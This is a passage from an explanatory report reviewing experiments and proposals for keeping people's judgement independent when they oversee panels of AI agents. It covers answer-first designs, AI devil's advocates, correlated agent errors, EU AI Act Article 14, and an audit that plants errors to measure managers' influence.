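Most of these tests involved one person and one AI, and the devil's advocates joined groups of people. None of the tests put one person into an ongoing discussion among several agents.

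### Answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing from medicine into research on AI advice. A cognitive forcing design makes people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion, just as a checklist makes a doctor think before settling on a diagnosis.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

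| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's score on the questions the AI got wrong, though people without any AI still did far better on those, and it made almost no difference to the overall score. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the figures imply that people scored about 72% on those when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have lost about as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

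The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. People found the forcing designs more complex but didn't trust or like them significantly less, although the experiment is usually cited for the idea that people dislike the designs that help them most. The stronger evidence for that idea is that liking or trusting the system more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong.

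Answering first can also make people too stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and recorded an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, after seeing it, and again after an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% before the prediction, 49.8% after it and 48.8% after the explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying it. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting prediction. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show how much that contributed to their stubbornness.

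Answering first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an essay-writing experiment in which people with enough time did best when they worked alone before getting access to a language model, while people under time pressure did best with access from the start. An executive with one round left to object may therefore gain little from filling in a blank form at that point. It would be better for her to write down her view before the agents begin, but this may not be enough on its own, since recording an answer gave doctors no measurable protection in the heart-sound trial.

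### Hiding the votes

A system can keep the agents' votes secret until the person has voted. This has almost no downside, and she can still use the votes afterwards. If the panel is unanimous, that may give her a good reason to reconsider.

The evidence is indirect. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on social media in which people conformed more to the majority when they were shown the percentage of commenters who agreed. A preregistered study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) varied when people saw an anchor. Their estimates covered an average of 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the background information, and 68% when they saw it afterwards. Showing the anchor later therefore weakened its effect, but the study had no group that saw no anchor, so we can't tell how much of the effect remained.

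Hiding the votes won't keep the executive's judgement independent if she can read three agents agreeing on a national launch. The system would also have to hide the discussion, or at least the parts that reveal which plan each agent supports. She would then have less to react to, so this design is better suited to a person who votes than to one who moderates.

### Adding a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group favours, whether or not they believe the objection. People often do this unconvincingly, and some worry that the others will dislike them for it. A language model can take the role without that social risk.

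Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction alone and saw an AI's prediction before the group discussed the case. In most groups, an agent running on GPT-3.5 challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's opinion. It either asked questions only at the start or kept replying throughout.

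Only the agent that kept challenging the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The result was borderline (p = 0.047) and was one of four such comparisons. None of the agents significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the defendants whom the researchers had deliberately left out of the AI's training data. A challenge would have been most useful for those defendants, because the AI was right about them only 48% of the time. The agent could not take this into account because it received the AI's predictions but no information about how the AI had been trained.

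Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. The agents also repeated themselves, and one participant suggested that the others "let the devil dance by its own".

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain in a newer trial. In the trial, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share it to find the best one. The executive is in a similar position when she alone knows about the budget cut.

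In two-thirds of the groups, a GPT-5 facilitator followed the chat without knowing the right answer. After a new message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an objection as devil's advocate. It intervened if the highest score was above 70. Objections scored highly when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. Groups with the facilitator chose the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

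The trial can't show how much the objections contributed, because the facilitator also sent summaries and nudges. A group's choice counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a lone holdout when the other two members already favoured the right candidate.

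An AI dissenter may make it easier for a person to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of the AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another preferred to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy.

In the experiments on AI panels, one dissenting advisor made people less willing to accept both good and bad advice. An agent that objects to every plan could have the same effect, since its objections don't help the executive tell which plans are bad. The agent would be more useful if it had to find something the executive can check. Manivannan's BoardroomAI has a sceptic agent that does roughly this by looking for shared assumptions, missing evidence and counterexamples, but Manivannan hasn't tested it with people.

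### Showing what the agents share

Lee and Lee propose that an interface should show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and highlight when several of them recycle the same evidence. They also propose a firewall between agents that would let one change its position only in response to outside evidence, not just because another agent disagrees.

The case for these cues is mostly mathematical. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping information as independent and therefore counts it twice. A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows how large this mistake can be. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong on about one question in twenty million. A correlation of 0.2 between them raises this to about one in 2,000.

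A label could show the executive how many independent votes the agents are worth. With the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured across nine models, three agents are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7 independent votes. The company would need to measure the correlation on its own questions. Listing the models' names isn't enough, because models from different developers also shared mistakes in Kohli's data.

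Nobody has shown that such a label changes what people do. It might also lead the executive to dismiss all three agents and lose good advice.

### Pauses and set questions

Lee and Lee also suggest slowing the discussion when agents converge quickly or the person's confidence rises. The system could delay showing that the agents agree, or ask her to reflect or justify her view. They haven't tested this either, and they acknowledge it would add to her workload.

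A system that pauses whenever the agents agree quickly might pause constantly, because the models in Shu's experiment were nearly always unanimous after a single exchange. Pausing before the agents read each other's answers would be more useful.

What the person does during the pause also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was given no questions.

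The trial by Ghosh and colleagues gives little reason to add either what-if questions or questions about assumptions. They recommend the questions about assumptions, and the group that answered those had the lowest overreliance, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group, not against the group without questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who had answered questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the AI's work accurately than people who had answered none. Dropouts also left the groups uneven, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the group without questions. If impatient people were more likely to quit when they had questions to answer, the comparison is biased.

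### Fewer requests for the person's opinion

Agents can also save a person's attention by asking for it less often. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that an agent ask when an action is risky or irreversible, or when the agent doesn't understand what the person wants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, so the person can judge related actions as a whole.

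Under BoardroomAI's more specific rule, the moderator asks the human about conflicting hard constraints, trade-offs between values, near ties that small changes could reverse, and contradictory sources. It also asks when it can't interpret a remark or has low confidence in its map of the argument. Other questions don't need a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of five agents that all recommend a command-line option that doesn't exist. Running the command, rather than taking another vote, would reveal the mistake.

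In a second study by Cohen and colleagues, 20 people solved puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time and showed its probability for each option. They scored 60.5%. The researchers then calculated that a selective rule, which took the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the next and the person's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%, higher than either the people or the AI.

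This is promising, but nobody worked under the rule, and the people had seen the AI's answer before giving their own. The rule would also have reduced the share of AI errors that were corrected from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the system would have kept some of the AI's confident mistakes.

### Reading the evidence first

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the evidence or the AI's summary first. They asked 278 people to rate four products they might buy for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They gave a new rating at each stage.

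The AI summaries influenced people more when they read them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and when the two conflicted, people's ratings followed the reviews more closely. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. If the same holds for the executive, reading the sales file first should limit the effect of the agents' framing, but reading it afterwards could still correct a misleading summary.

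The experiment measured influence, not accuracy. A sales file also takes much longer to read than a few reviews, so a company could have the executive read only the documents behind the main disputed claims. But if the agents select those documents, they can still frame the decision by what they leave out, so she also needs to be able to search the rest.

Access to sources helps most when a person can act on what she finds. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that users need to be able to identify assumptions, challenge them and see how the conclusion changes. BoardroomAI would support part of this by storing each piece of evidence with its location, retrieval time and a digital fingerprint of its content, so the executive can open the original and check whether it has changed.

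### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, some of these choices will soon have legal consequences. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

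The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits (*AllotNet*, 2026). The list doesn't include product launches, so the executive's meeting would probably fall outside Article 14. Article 14 would apply to a welfare office that used the same agents to assess claims.

The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

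Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard because people can know about it and still not notice it in themselves. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three steps organisations could take to make oversight effective: require an independent judgement before showing the recommendation, ask for written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and audit a sample of the agreements. Article 14 specifies none of them. Asking for reasons in both cases is sensible and easy to adopt, because a form that demands an explanation only for disagreement makes agreeing the easier choice.

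An organisation also needs to find out whether its oversight works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the output, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove the oversight is good. Reviewers might be correcting things that were already right.

### A test an organisation could run

A company could use old decisions to measure how much its managers influence a panel of agents, so that nothing depends on the results. For example, ten managers could each take 20 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a partner signed on time, and ten questions with two defensible options, such as whether to launch regionally or nationally.

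1. For 50 of the 200 yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, the company plants an error in the material that all the agents read.
2. For each of the 100 questions with two defensible options, a coin flip decides which option the agents favour at the start.
3. On a random half of all the questions, the manager records an answer before seeing the discussion.
4. The manager joins after round two, says whatever they like and records a final answer when the discussion ends.
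5. A program runs a copy of each discussion from the moment the manager joined, giving the agents only a request to continue.

The copy shows what the agents would have decided without the manager. Here are some invented results for the yes-or-no questions.

| | Right with and without the manager | Right only with the manager | Right only without the manager | Wrong with and without the manager |
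|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error (50) | 4 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| No planted error (150) | 135 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The result differed in 30 of the 200 discussions (15%), and 21 of those 30 changes (70%) were for the better. Accuracy was 74% without the managers and 80% with them.

The 15% includes some random changes that had nothing to do with the managers. The company can estimate how many by running a second copy without the manager. If the two copies without the manager differ on 12 questions, about 12 of the 30 changes would be expected even if the agents had ignored everything the managers said. These random changes should go equally often in both directions, so on average they don't affect the rise from 74% to 80%.

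The 70% leaves out the mistakes that managers failed to correct. A manager who changed only one result, and changed it correctly, would score 100%. In this example, 26 of the 50 discussions with a planted error still ended with the wrong answer.

The gain of six points depends on how many errors the company planted. Accuracy rose by 38 points on questions with a planted error and fell by about 4.7 points on the others. If such errors affect a share *e* of real questions, the expected change is

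38e − 4.7(1 − e)

The managers have no net effect on accuracy when *e* is about 11%. If only 5% of real questions contain such an error, they would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. Even this estimate assumes that they would behave the same way when errors are rare, and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

The managers' own answers need separate measures, because a manager can reject the agents' answer without changing the result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often people follow right advice, override wrong advice, follow wrong advice and override right advice. These counts don't show who influenced whom, because the agents may be repeating a manager's own mistake. The managers' first answers help settle this, but writing them down may make managers harder to sway, so they do this on only half of the questions.

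On the questions with two defensible options, the coin flips measure the agents' influence on the managers, as in Anthropic's trial with data analysts. Suppose managers choose a regional launch on 35 of 50 questions when the agents lean towards it and on 20 of 50 when the agents lean towards a national launch. The agents' lean then changes the share of regional choices by 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 49. This difference doesn't show whether the managers had good reasons to follow the agents.

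Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in everyday work too, and giving people who miss them a break or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. But they warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. A manager whose appraisal depends on finding planted errors may learn to spot those and pay less attention to the rest of the plan. The company would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on the decision.
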